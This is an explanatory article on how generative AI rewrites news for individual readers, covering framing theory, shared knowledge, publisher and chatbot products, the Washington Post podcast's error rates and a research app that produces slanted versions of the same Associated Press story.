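# Personalized Rewriting of News by Generative AI and Its Effects on Shared Facts

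## What it means to rewrite the news for one reader

Personalized rewriting of news is the use of generative AI to turn one published report into different versions for different readers. It relies on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text and can write, summarize and answer questions in ordinary language. The model takes a report and any known or inferred information about a reader, and returns an account of the same event that may be shorter, simpler, more cheerful or closer to the reader's politics.

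Journalists were tailoring stories to different audiences long before generative AI. For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026), Yu, Chi and colleagues interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific. One of them, at a German public broadcaster, had covered research on music and recovery from surgery using Taylor Swift for younger listeners and Metallica for older ones. A newsroom can produce two or three such versions by hand. A model can write one for each reader, and readers can request their own from a chatbot without the newsroom knowing. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 percent of people across its markets used chatbots for news weekly. Of those users, 34 percent asked for summaries and 30 percent wanted the news made easier to understand.

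A neighbouring task, the rewriting of fact-checks, has a formal definition that carries over well. *Same Verdict, Different Readers (2026)* treats the rewriter as a probability distribution over texts:

$$y \sim \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid c, \mathcal{E}, v, y_0, p)$$

Here $y$ is the new text and $\pi_\theta$ the model. The model receives a claim $c$, the evidence $\mathcal{E}$, the verdict $v$ on the claim, the existing explanation $y_0$, and a reader profile $p$ that covers traits such as demographics, news habits and ways of thinking. For any one fact-check, only $p$ varies from reader to reader, and the rewrite fails if it departs from the evidence or the verdict. Rewriting ordinary news is harder because a report has no verdict that every version must keep. Somebody has to decide which of its statements are core facts, meaning the checkable statements a reader needs to reconstruct what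 happened and why it matters.

Rewriting a story for one reader is different from selecting which stories that reader sees, though people often confuse the two. A social media feed selects stories, so two readers with different feeds get different news, but either can open the other's article and find the same words. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *News Customization with AI*, describe their method as "unbundling presentation from coverage". Their app takes its events from the Associated Press, and readers move sliders to change how opinionated, complex or politically slanted each article is.

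Personalized news rewriting differs from deliberate persuasion in its purpose, which a reader can't see from the text. A campaign writer starts from a conclusion and looks for words that will persuade a voter of it, sometimes tailoring them to the voter's personal traits (microtargeting). A news rewriter starts from a report and adapts it to what the reader wants. A conservative who asks for the conservative version gets something she probably half believes already, and nobody set out to change her mind. The version may influence her anyway, and a one-line change of instructions would turn the same software into a campaign tool.

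### A ladder of changes

Rewriting a news story can mean anything from reformatting it to making it false. An invented sentence helps show these changes in order: "Consumer prices rose 3.1 percent in the year to October, down from 3.4 percent in the year to September, as fuel got cheaper while rents kept climbing, the national statistics office said on Tuesday."

| What changes | The sentence afterwards |
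|---|---|
| Format | Inflation, October: 3.1%. September: 3.4%. Fuel: cheaper. Rents: still climbing. Source: national statistics office, Tuesday. |
| Length | Inflation slowed to 3.1 percent in October. |
| Reading level | Things cost about 3 percent more than they did a year ago. Prices are still going up, but not as fast as before. Fuel got cheaper, but rents went up. |
| Tone | Some welcome relief: inflation eased to 3.1 percent in October from 3.4 percent in September, with cheaper fuel helping, though rents kept climbing. |
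| Frame | Tenants are still paying for inflation. Rents kept climbing in October, and even cheaper fuel only brought the overall rate down from 3.4 to 3.1 percent. |
| Facts | Prices fell 0.3 percent in October as fuel got cheaper. |

The bulleted version omits nothing important. The short version drops the causes and the source. The simple version also drops the source and rounds a figure, but it adds a point the original leaves the reader to infer, that prices still rise when inflation slows. The last version is false because someone subtracted 3.1 from 3.4 and mistook a fall in the yearly inflation rate for a fall in prices, an error that can occur even in a well-meant summary.

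The media professionals whom Yu and colleagues interviewed would let AI change a story's form (language, length, format and tone) but wanted to keep control of its meaning (factual claims, interpretation and stance). Changing the form can change the meaning, however. One producer pointed out that "they opened their shops again" is neutral, while "they could open their shops again" implies that someone had been stopping them. Shortening a story can also change its frame. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives the example of a BBC story about undeclared meat in South Africa. The human summary listed donkey, water buffalo and goat in burgers and sausages, while a model's summary described the country as "hit by a growing scandal".

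### What a frame is

Scholars use the word "frame" loosely, and de Vreese and Lecheler note in *Framing Theory* that no single definition is generally accepted. The most useful one for news comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news, in which foreign civil wars were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, the moral judgment was that they were atheistic aggressors, and the remedy was to support the other side. A frame need not include all four elements. The tenant version of the inflation sentence includes only a problem and a cause. A further sentence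 about a rent cap would add a remedy.

An experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells, shows how much this can matter. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain; the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent. They also described the same programs by deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain; under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. With this wording, only 22 percent chose the certain option. Saving 200 of 600 and losing 400 of 600 are the same outcome, so a fact-checker who compared the two descriptions would find no error in either.

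Entman added two cautions that apply to tailored news. First, frames work by omission as much as by emphasis, so a version can mislead even if every statement in it is accurate. Second, a frame in a text does not always affect the reader. She may notice a passing remark that fits her beliefs and overlook a heavily emphasized point that doesn't. Entman was thinking of one text with a large audience, where a given frame would affect some people and not others. A system with a reader profile can, in principle, choose a frame that will affect each reader, but whether it succeeds is an empirical question.

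### Four layers of a shared baseline

The fear about tailored news is that members of a public will lose their shared baseline, meaning what they hold in common. That baseline has several layers, and each can fail while the others hold. Suppose Anna and Ben are neighbours. If Ben's feed never shows him the inflation report that Anna reads, they don't share the event, a failure of selection that can happen without any rewriting. If both get the report but Ben's shorter version leaves out the rent figures, they share the event but not all the facts. If both get every figure, but Anna reads about squeezed tenants and Ben about welcome relief, they have the same facts with different interpretations.

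This third layer needs care, because people in a democracy have always interpreted the same facts differently, and it would be alarming if they never did. A subtler problem is that personalized frames can make public opinion harder to measure. Entman imagined an issue with three possible frames that win 40, 50 and 60 percent approval, and doubted that anyone could say which figure was the public's real opinion. When each citizen reads about the issue in a different frame, a poll combines answers based on different descriptions, and nobody may notice.

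Common knowledge is the fourth layer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains it with a class whose instructor will be late. If each student knows this privately, the students have mutual knowledge, but each may think that she alone knows. Once a student says it aloud, each knows that the others know, and knows that they know that she knows, and so on. Write $E\varphi$ for "everyone in the group knows $\varphi$". Mutual knowledge is just $E\varphi$, while common knowledge is the endless conjunction

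$$C\varphi = E\varphi \wedge EE\varphi \wedge EEE\varphi \wedge \dots$$

An old puzzle shows why it matters whether people know what others know. Two diners at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so both already know that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy and says he will ring a bell until the messy ones wipe their faces. At the first ring neither moves. Each now reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce and wiped at once, so both wipe their faces at the second ring. The cook told them something they both already knew, but without his announcement neither could have worked out that her own face was messy, because neither would have known that the other knew somebody was messy.

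A front page or an evening broadcast tells people the news and also lets them assume that others across the country have heard it. A personalized version doesn't, because Anna can't tell from her copy what Ben's contains. When a union and an employer bargain over pay, both may have read the same 3.1 percent figure, but talks go faster if each can assume the other has read it too. Philosophers doubt that people ever reach an infinite series of knowing that others know that they know, but for news it is enough that people know something and know that others know it. Personalized rewriting could weaken this shared knowledge even if it never got a fact wrong. One editor interviewed by Yu and colleagues called it journalism's "campfire" aspect, the space where people chat about information they all have.

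### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

Worry about personalized news is older than generative AI. In his 1995 book *Being Digital*, Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, imagined a newspaper of only the pages its reader wanted and called it "The Daily Me". He paired it with a "Daily Us" for Sunday afternoons, when readers might prefer surprises. He also imagined a slider that would move "literally and politically from left to right" and modify stories about public affairs. He therefore foresaw rewriting as well as selection, though he expected that software would for some time filter stories only by their headers, and put agents that read whole stories in the distant future. Elon University's database of early internet predictions includes the Daily Me passage and a companion passage in which such an agent reads every newswire and prints a newspaper "in an edition of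 one".

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took the Daily Me as a warning. Harvard Magazine's *The Internet* quotes him describing newspapers, magazines and broadcasters as "great general-interest intermediaries" that gave people shared experiences and chance encounters with unfamiliar ideas. In *A prison of our own design*, an extract from his book *#Republic*, Sunstein (2017) argued that echo chambers make it harder for a country to settle on good policies and help falsehoods survive correction. His claims were more cautious than his titles suggest. In an interview with Harvard Law School, he would not say that people had become more isolated from diverse views, only that many like to isolate themselves, and a sceptical review from the Richmond Fed notes his concession that "most people do not consume news in a partisan way". In *Shaking Hands*, Schudson argued that Sunstein's concern was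 exaggerated because common experience also comes from everyday life, which he said had not been shrinking.

Eli Pariser blamed personalized filters rather than readers. He described the filter bubble to The Marginalian (2011) as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", and the filters build it whether or not the reader asks. Like Sunstein's self-sorting readers, these filters could only choose among texts that already existed. Every article in a filter bubble had an author and other readers, and an outsider could look it up.

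Generative models lift that restriction. Sarkar (2026), in *Filter Babel*, quotes Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu asking "why generate the same article for two different people" when a model can as easily write two. In Sarkar's thought experiment, a woman hears a colleague mention a documentary about the 1996 Everest disaster. She has seen one too and wonders whether it was the same film, but she doesn't ask, because her version was made for her. Angelica Quicksey of New_ Public, the organization that Pariser now co-directs, calls the result a "filter bubble of one". Johnson, in *We Don't Have to Build the Filter Bubble of One*, writes that the old bubble "at least had other people in it". Researchers have tended to count which stories reach which people, but that count misses differences introduced by rewriting. As Yu and colleagues point out, two people can count as having seen the same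 story and come away with materially different information.

### Two rival claims

One claim is that tailoring the news divides the public. *The Generative AI Paradox (2026)* gives an extreme form of this claim, describing "personalized synthetic realities" and a society in which each side can produce credible-looking documents supporting incompatible accounts of the world. That form involves fabrication, while a milder one involves only accurate reports, framed differently. The milder form would divide the public only if the versions differed in substance and not just in length, readers ended up with the ones that suited their side, reading them changed what people believed, and the rest of life (Schudson's point) failed to even out the differences.

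The other claim is that tailoring helps people understand the news. Chopra and colleagues trace much of the public's dissatisfaction with news to outlets presenting it in ways that are too negative, slanted, technical or opinionated. If so, a rewriter can fix the presentation without changing the facts. One journalist in Yu and colleagues' study wanted versions for households in Germany where German is not the first language. Her case also weakens the first claim, because a single text for everybody creates no shared facts among people who can't follow it. Sarkar is pessimistic about private media, but he thinks a personal AI tutor that shows people conflicting evidence could make them harder to fool than broadcasting did. All of this requires that simplified versions keep the facts accurate and that readers want clarity more than news that confirms their views.

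Both claims could be true, but of different kinds of changes. The same app can simplify an inflation report or slant it to suit the reader's politics, and we can learn little about slanting from evidence about simplifying.

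## Who rewrites the news today: publishers, platforms and chatbots

A publisher can rewrite its own news report, a platform such as a search engine can rewrite it before it reaches the reader, and a chatbot can rewrite it when the reader asks. Who controls the text matters mostly because it determines who can fix it. An editor can correct or withdraw her own paper's AI summary, but she usually can't see a chatbot's version of the same article, let alone change it.

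Much AI-written news isn't personalized. Waugh (2026) reports in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that this reporter produces more than 50 stories a day. Newsquest, a regional publisher in Britain, has more than 30 "AI-assisted reporters" whose software drafts stories for a human to check, according to the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026). Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* describes a company that lets one-person newsrooms automate their writing, publishing and marketing. Whatever their quality, these stories are the same for every reader, so they don't raise the concern about many versions of one story.

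### Publishers and "liquid content"

The industry calls tailored news "liquid content", which the Reuters Institute defines as content that adapts "in real time based on the viewer's context, location, time, or interaction". To make it, publishers would have to produce smaller pieces that software can reassemble, instead of whole articles. Ezra Eeman, head of strategy at the Dutch public broadcaster NPO, had already described media as turning "fluid" in a talk reported in *How AI is reshaping editorial formats* (Vijay, 2025). He said that one well-researched article could become hundreds of versions.

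People in the industry disagree about what counts as "liquid content". In Digiday's *WTF is liquid content?*, the media consultant Dmitry Shishkin reserves the term for content that adapts to the individual user, and calls an article that AI has turned into audio "multimodality". This distinction is useful because most of what publishers have released so far is multimodality or adapts only slightly to the user.

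The head of AI work at Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, talks about tailoring news to readers, but the tool Yle has built is for its staff. Jyri Kivimäki told the European Science-Media Hub in *Bringing tailored AI tools into the newsroom* (2026) that AI allows "seamless packaging of news for different needs", with background for one reader and plain bullet points for another. On the ladder of changes, that would mean adjusting length and reading level. Staff use the tool, YleGPT, to transcribe interviews, draft text, search the archive and turn podcasts into articles. Kivimäki describes no product that gives individual readers their own version of the news.

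Other publishers do have something in front of readers. The Reuters Institute describes the products from Scroll, VG and the BBC in the table below, and OpenAI's *How news organizations are using AI to advance their vital missions* (2026) describes those from Le Monde and BILD. (OpenAI supplies the technology and is advertising it, so its account is a list of uses with no errors in it.)

| Product | What the reader gets | Rung of the ladder | Who shares the same text |
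|---|---|---|---|
| Le Monde's audio, France | Any article read aloud as soon as it appears | Format | Everybody |
| BBC football bulletins, a trial | Daily audio news of one club, in a regional accent | Format | Fans of the same club |
| Scroll's slider, India | An explainer with more or less context | Length | Readers who choose the same setting |
| VG's catch-up message, Norway | What has happened since the last visit | Length | Readers who last came at the same time |
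| BILD's assistant Hey_, Germany | Answers to the reader's own questions | Format and length, and possibly frame, depending on the question | Possibly nobody |

BILD's assistant, Hey_, is by far the largest of these tools for which OpenAI gives a figure, with more than 250 million questions answered. It also gives the publisher the least control over what each reader sees, because the reader's question sets the angle. Someone who asks it whether a pension reform will leave her worse off will get an answer about losses.

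The San Francisco Standard, a local news start-up, has gone further than the others toward a briefing for one person. OpenAI's *How The San Francisco Standard is building an AI-first local news experience* (2026) dates the first version of the Standard's subscriber app to early April 2026. The app opens with an AI-written briefing based on each subscriber's interests, location and reading habits, down to topics as narrow as "ocean swimming". It selects and rewrites stories and adjusts their format and length. Audio briefings are planned. The project had a grant from the Lenfest Institute, which gets money from OpenAI, and the write-up gives neither subscriber numbers nor any measure of accuracy, so it is weak evidence that the app works.

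Selecting stories for each reader remains safer than rewriting them. In September 2026, Arc XP, a technology company that began inside The Washington Post, launched an engine that personalizes news home pages. The company promised that the newsroom "still decides what leads" (Arc XP, 2026).

### The Washington Post's podcast

In December 2025, The Washington Post released "Your Personal Podcast" in its app as a public beta, or unfinished version. According to Digiday, listeners can choose topics, hosts and length. Software picks about four top stories based on the listener's reading and listening history, and two synthetic hosts discuss them.

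Before the podcast's release, Washington Post staff tested its scripts by marking each one as publishable or not. Over three rounds, between 68 and 84 percent failed, according to internal results obtained by Tani (2025) in *‘Iterate through’*. Staff described mispronunciations, misattributed quotes, invented quotes, and passages that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's position. The internal review concluded that further small changes to the model's instructions were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes". The product team recommended releasing the podcast anyway, with a label. According to NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025), a note in the app advised listeners to "verify information" against the source material, which is impractical for people listening on their way to work.

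The failure rates of 68 to 84 percent can't be converted into a rate of false statements, because testers had instructions to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, and a pass-or-fail mark doesn't separate a mangled surname from a made-up quotation. The kinds of errors are more informative than their frequency. The Post meant to change only format and length, but the errors included invented quotes, which change the facts, and sources' views presented as the paper's own, which change the frame.

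Mistakes in a personalized script are also harder to catch. When a newspaper misquotes a minister, thousands of people see the error and one of them, often the minister's press officer, complains. A listener who hears an invented quote in her personalized podcast may be the only person who hears it.

Semafor's *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* noted that Yahoo had announced a product almost identical to the Post's that week. A Post spokesperson defended the release as normal product development, in which a company tests in public and formally launches only what succeeds. That approach is reasonable for a music app but less clearly suited to a product that quotes people.

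VG, the Norwegian tabloid behind the catch-up message, has a new app, VG X, that replaces articles entirely with summaries that AI updates around the clock, according to the Reuters Institute's *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2026* (2026). An algorithm groups VG's own articles and videos into stories, and editors request changes directly in the app. VG X rewrites news much more heavily than anything in the table, mostly by changing its format and length. VG's editor-in-chief, Gard Steiro, presented it as a news service that needs very little human labour and did not emphasise tailoring it to individual readers.

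None of these products has a political setting, and no large publisher appears to offer one. Such a setting is technically possible, since Chopra and colleagues put a slant control in their research app. The obstacle seems to be editorial. The media professionals in the study by Yu and colleagues wanted humans to keep control of interpretation and stance, and a newspaper that published a left and a right version of the same story would have trouble saying which one it stood behind.

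### Platforms between the newsroom and the reader

Platforms are less cautious about this, since the reputation at stake is partly someone else's. In December 2024 the BBC complained about the AI summaries of notifications on Apple's iPhones. One summary, shown under the BBC's name, included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps the following month. The feature was only supposed to shorten alerts. Because it condensed whichever ones had accumulated on a particular phone, the BBC couldn't know what its readers were seeing until someone sent in a screenshot.

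Google is more careful with breaking news. According to the Reuters Institute, its AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above some search results, were appearing on about 10 percent of American results pages in January 2026. Google mostly switches them off for the latest news and shows links to original reporting, but they do appear for background questions related to the news. This is a sensible precaution for facts, but a rewrite has the most room to change a story's frame in the background, which covers causes and blame.

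Some apps exist only to summarize other people's journalism. According to Vijay's report of the talk, Eeman warned that one of them, Particle, could produce summaries that strip away the original reporting. Eight months later, Tobitt (2025) reported in *The Observer signs deal to appear on AI news platform Particle* that the British paper had become Particle's first UK partner. According to the Reuters Institute, the Finnish start-up Freepress launched summaries of other websites' news in September 2025 and says it is negotiating licences. These services mainly shorten the news, but a summary drawn from several outlets also has to use one frame where the outlets had several, and the reader can't tell whose it is.

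Vijay describes Facebook's "Imagined for You" as generating a feed around a user's interests. It was a prototype in early 2025, so it counts as an announced feature rather than a released one.

### Briefings for one person

A chatbot doesn't need an existing article to start from. *Claude's ability to remix 'liquid content' is 'serious challenge for news media'* (Tobitt, 2026) describes an example that Nic Newman, the former lead author of the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report, gave a British industry audience in July 2026. Newman had asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude about the heatwaves in the UK, including how the country compares on air conditioning and what the previous temperature records were. Claude gave him questions and answers, graphs he could filter by region of the world, and the national weather service's warnings. No newspaper had published that piece, so there was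 no original to compare it with.

Some services rewrite news for users without waiting for a question. The Reuters Institute described two in January 2026. OpenAI's Pulse, then open only to professional subscribers, makes a set of cards based on what the user has asked ChatGPT. Huxe, built by former Google engineers, makes an audio briefing from the user's email, interests and the day's top news. New web browsers such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas can also read sites on a user's behalf and compile a news summary.

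All of these change format and length, and they can also change the framing without any political intent. Suppose a central bank cuts interest rates. A briefing based on an inbox full of letters from a mortgage lender will sensibly lead with cheaper repayments, while one based on a pensioner's inbox will lead with lower returns on savings. Both are accurate and useful, but the two readers learn different facts about the same decision. Users can also get openly slanted news by asking a chatbot to tell it from the left or the right, without needing a slider or an editor's approval.

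Shuwei Fang, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, thinks this will become the normal way to make news. At the Copenhagen meeting that the Reuters Institute covered, she predicted a move from a "stock model", in which a newsroom makes a product for people to consume, to a "flow model", in which software writes the text for a particular user at the moment of reading. Publishers would then sell to software agents, which would deal with people. Fang worries that publishers would lose sight of what their audiences need. Florent Daudens, who runs a start-up that offers media companies AI agents for production work, disagreed at the same meeting. He argued that a publisher that watches what agents request might learn more about its audience than it knows now. Both are forecasts, and which one proves right probably depends on whether AI companies choose to share those requests.

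### What executives expect

News executives largely expect something like this. The Reuters Institute surveyed 280 digital leaders in 51 countries and territories for its January 2026 report. Three-quarters expected "agentic" tools, meaning AI that carries out tasks like browsing by itself, to have a large or very large impact on the industry. They also expected search engines to send them 43 percent less traffic within three years. Google search traffic to more than 2,500 sites had already fallen by a third in the year to November 2025, though the institute couldn't say how much of the fall was due to AI Overviews. The institute selected the respondents, so their views may not represent those of all news executives.

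They were much less enthusiastic about their own AI projects. Only 13 percent called the effects transformational, while 44 percent called them promising and 42 percent called them limited. On the whole, they planned to do more original reporting and less general news, which many expect chatbots to take over. This is sound business for any single publisher, but it's a little worrying for a shared baseline of facts, since routine reports of what happened yesterday are what most people have in common and what chatbots need as raw material.

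### What people actually do

The public is adopting AI for news more slowly. The best measure available is the Digital News Report, which surveys about 2,000 people in each of 48 markets. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) puts the share of people who use chatbots for news every week at 10 percent, up from 7 percent a year earlier. Use doubled in Greece and South Korea but didn't grow in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. Only 1 percent of people call AI their main source of news.

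The Reuters Institute finds that weekly use is 17 percent in the youngest age group and 5 percent in the oldest. It is 19 percent among people extremely interested in news and 7 percent among those with little interest. Use is also above average on the far left (16 percent) and the far right (15 percent). The institute attributes this to politically engaged people being more interested in news, which is plausible. Even so, the readers most likely to want a slanted version are already among the most likely to have a tool that could write one.

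The most common use of chatbots for news is asking a follow-up question (42 percent of users). About a third of users get the latest news this way, and roughly as many ask for summaries. A third ask the chatbot to judge whether a source is reliable, even though the chatbot also rewrites the source. Converting news from one format to another is not among the top three uses in any country, so chatbot users rarely ask for the kind of liquid content that publishers find easiest to produce. When asked about personalized news, readers are wary of missing out.

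Among people who use chatbots for news, 44 percent trust the news they get from them, compared with 17 percent of people who don't and 20 percent overall. Using chatbots may increase trust, but people who already trust them are also more likely to try them, and a survey taken at a single time can't separate these two explanations. Trust also doesn't establish accuracy, and the Reuters Institute cites a European Broadcasting Union study in which leading assistants misrepresented news content almost half the time.

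People who get news from chatbots say they click through to the original source about as often as people who get it from search engines or social media. In the same research, 42 percent of chatbot news users say they always or often do so, compared with 44 percent of search users and 36 percent of social media users. Among all respondents, the figures are 4 percent for chatbots, 19 percent for search engines and 17 percent for social media. The chatbot figure is so low mainly because only 9 percent of respondents in the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked the question use a chatbot for news. All these figures are self-reported, and people tend to overstate how often they check sources.

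The most common reason chatbot, search and social media users give for opening the original article is wanting more detail. Chatbot users give this reason less often (51 percent, against 59 percent for search and 60 percent for social media) and are more likely to say they want to verify the story or find out about its source. More than half of chatbot news users don't regularly open the article behind the answer. For now, most of them also get plenty of other news, and 38 percent are the heavy, keen consumers that the Reuters Institute calls "news lovers", compared with 22 percent of the public.

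## How a system turns one article into many versions

The reader profile that guides a rewrite comes either from settings the reader picks or from software that guesses what she is like from her behavior.

### Chosen and inferred profiles

In TailorMadeTimes, the phone app that Chopra and colleagues built for their research, a reader's profile is a single label that she chooses herself. She can have her news less complex or more positive but not both, because the app's sliders change one quality at a time. Each article can have up to eight versions: regular, entertaining, more positive, more negative, less complex, liberal, conservative and "facts only". No reader could choose from all eight, since some got the political settings and others got "facts only".

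An inferred profile takes no effort from the reader and can be much more detailed. The Washington Post's podcast and The San Francisco Standard's briefing both draw on what a subscriber has read or heard before. But clicking on an article shows interest and is weak evidence of agreement. A nurse who reads everything about vaccine sceptics because her patients keep asking may look like a sceptic to the software. If it then adjusts her news to suit a sceptic, she has no setting to correct and no reason to suspect a mistake. Similarly, the app in the TailorMadeTimes experiment gave each reader in the control group one unlabelled version at random, and they didn't know that others existed.

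### The TailorMadeTimes pipeline

The app takes in an average of 112 Associated Press articles a day and passes each one through a chain of what the researchers call agents. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions and a single job. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o models, which were state of the art when they ran the experiments in late 2024 and early 2025.

The first agent uses a rule for each slider to determine which versions a story can have. Stories about death or terror can't become entertaining or more positive. Sports and lifestyle stories get no political versions because there is little in them to slant. These rules would still allow liberal and conservative versions of a story about a terror attack. A reader who asks for an unavailable version gets a short explanation.

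A second agent condenses the AP article into the regular version, which is about 300 words long. The other versions all start from this summary rather than the AP's text, so they are all likely to lack anything it leaves out and can all repeat any mistake in it.

Other agents then draft the variants. Each has a description of the style it should produce, sample rewrites with explanations, and facts too recent for the model to know, such as who is president. It must keep the article's event, length and logic, and it must change the emphasis and framing without misleading, omitting or fabricating. The last requirement is hard to meet because, as Entman warned, frames work by omission as well as by emphasis. The agent therefore has to judge in every sentence whether it is slanting the story or misleading the reader.

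The agent drafts in two passes. It first lists the sentences it could change, with a reason for each change. It then reviews the list and makes only the changes that fit both the general rules and the requested style. The second pass can catch a careless suggestion, but the same model proposes and reviews the changes, so it may well overlook the same problems both times.

An editor agent writes a title, an opening summary and any push notifications for each version. The notifications use the slant the reader chose and arrive up to four times a day, so even a reader who rarely opens the app gets news in that slant.

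Finally, OpenAI's moderation tool screens everything for harmful content. If it flags any version, the app withholds the whole article and the researchers review it. Unflagged articles go out immediately. The tool looks for unsafe text, so a calm and false sentence would pass. Research assistants did compare the versions with the AP originals during the study, but since publication was automatic, they can only have caught most errors afterwards. (By the researchers' automated measure, more than nine in ten core facts survived the rewriting.)

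All the versions exist before any reader asks for one, so moving the slider switches between finished texts. Everyone on the same setting reads the same words, and an outsider could compare the versions, which is rarely possible with a chatbot's answers.

### One story in eight versions

On February 12, 2025, the app carried a story about Republican lawmakers who objected to parts of President Trump's government cuts, which the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), led by Elon Musk, was making. The table shows how each version describes the same three things.

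| Version | What the lawmakers are doing | Musk | The court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | "voicing concerns" | "billionaire" | "legal challenges" |
| Conservative | "expressing thoughtful concerns" | "prominent entrepreneur" | "predictable legal challenges" |
| Liberal | "voicing concerns" | "billionaire" | "widespread legal challenges" |
| More positive | "engaging in constructive discussions" | "visionary entrepreneur" | "national discussions" |
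| More negative | "increasingly alarmed" | "billionaire" | "a wave of legal challenges" |
| Entertaining | "raising eyebrows" | "billionaire entrepreneur" | "a storm of legal challenges" |
| Less complex | "worried" | "billionaire" | "legal challenges" |
| Facts only | "have expressed concerns" | no description | "legal challenges" |

Most of the differences between versions are in the adjectives, and many of the rest are in the verbs. Senator Katie Britt of Alabama "criticized cuts" to medical research grants in the regular version and "voiced her commitment" to research in the positive one. Republicans "push back" in the regular headline, "balance support" with local concerns in the conservative one and "collaborate" in the positive one, while the liberal headline uses the phrase "bipartisan criticism". The order of information also changes, but only within sentences. The regular summary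 opens with lawmakers raising concerns, whereas the conservative one opens with lawmakers backing the reforms and mentions the concerns after a "but". The paragraphs are in the same order in all eight versions.

Some of the changes affect content as well as tone. The positive version omits the cuts, court cases and deportations that the regular version mentions. Its reader reads that Republicans are helping to refine an ambitious plan, and could be puzzled when a colleague brings up the court cases.

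The riskiest changes involve named people, because a new phrase there becomes a claim about what somebody said. In the conservative version, Britt stresses a "need to balance fiscal responsibility" with research. In the liberal version, Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas warns that cuts to food aid could worsen hunger around the world. In the entertaining version, the House speaker, Mike Johnson, praises "a much-needed spring cleaning". None of these statements are in the regular version that the agents worked from, so the model probably added them, but a reader would take them as reporting. The Plain Dealer in Cleveland, where reporters feed in information and AI writes the articles, has a similar problem. Staff there told Columbia Journalism Review that quotes are what the AI is most likely to get wrong.

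Even the "facts only" version has a frame. It drops the word "billionaire", which is factual. In the regular version, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer "accused" the administration of bypassing debate in Congress, and in the facts-only version he "stated" that it had. "Stated" sounds more neutral, but it gives the accusation a little more authority.

Chopra and colleagues tested whether people could notice the differences. They showed pairs of articles, each with the regular version and an unlabeled rewrite, to 1,169 people, aiming for equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. About 80 percent correctly identified the entertaining, positive, negative and simplified versions. About 70 percent correctly identified the liberal, conservative and facts-only versions, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. If everyone who couldn't tell was guessing, then about 30 percent guessed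 wrong, another 30 percent guessed right, and only about 40 percent saw the difference. Participants could also compare both texts, while a reader of the app normally has only one.

The raters also found the facts-only articles less negative and less liberal than the regular ones. The researchers consider this a natural result of removing opinion. The subject matter probably contributed too. Most of those articles covered the first weeks of Trump's second term, when the government was under heavy criticism, so removing judgments would remove more criticism than praise.

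### Two true sentences about inflation

A system can slant an article without loaded adjectives by changing what a figure is compared with. Chopra and colleagues give an example from the Biden years, in which the conservative version calls inflation "still above its target" and the liberal version calls it "significantly down from its peak". Suppose inflation peaked at 9 percent, the target is 2 and the latest figure is 3. Both descriptions are true, since inflation is one point above the target and six points below the peak. But the conservative reader gets the impression that the government has failed to finish the job, while the liberal reader gets the impression that it has nearly finished.

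The pair also suggests that the app takes "conservative" to mean mostly friendly to the Republican side, which isn't what every conservative wants from the news. The conservative version presents a Democratic president's record negatively and, in the DOGE story, a Republican president's favorably. Under a Republican president, the two inflation sentences would presumably change places. The regular DOGE story includes Moran's warning that disruption to food aid could leave American-grown produce to spoil. In the conservative version, this becomes a concern about distributing the produce "efficiently". For a Republican farmer in Kansas, the risk of spoiled crops may have been the most important thing in the article.

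### Assembling a story from stored facts

The other way to make many versions is to start from separate pieces of news instead of a finished article. Circa, a news app launched in October 2012, stored news as "points", each a fact, quote, statistic, event or image, which its editors combined into stories. David Cohn, its director of news, explained in an article for Poynter (2014) that a writer who added a quote had to enter the speaker's name and title in separate fields. Staff could then search the database for every quote from Eric Holder, then US attorney general, about the tax authorities from the previous six months.

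Circa also recorded which points each reader had already seen, so that someone following a story could skip the background she knew. This inferred profile required far less guesswork than most, because it covered only what she had read on the app, not her beliefs.

People had to do all of this by hand. By June 2013, Circa had 14 employees producing 40 to 60 stories a day, according to Nieman Lab. A team of 12 searched outlets from the BBC to The New York Times and broke down what they found, and readers who followed a story on the web could see a list of its source articles (Cooperstein, 2013). Cohn told Patterson (2025), in *The renewed relevance of flexible content systems*, that even a team working around the clock could barely keep up with the biggest stories of the day. The app never attracted many users, and by June 2015 Nieman Lab was considering what the industry could learn from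 it.

LLMs remove much of that labour because they can extract facts and quotes from reporting and write them up again. Cohn, now at Advance, an American publisher of local news, is testing a system that treats an article as a database query. The query collects the relevant facts, quotes and dates, and a model turns them into a news story or a video script. Cohn's *AI helps us revisit old journalism territory* describes the aim as "an evolving database of information" that would reshape an article whenever something new came in from the world or the reader. The San Francisco Standard's $150,000 grant from the Lenfest Institute also supports an experimental content system that doesn't use articles as its basic unit, according to thehuman2ai's *SF Standard AI-powered news app* (2026).

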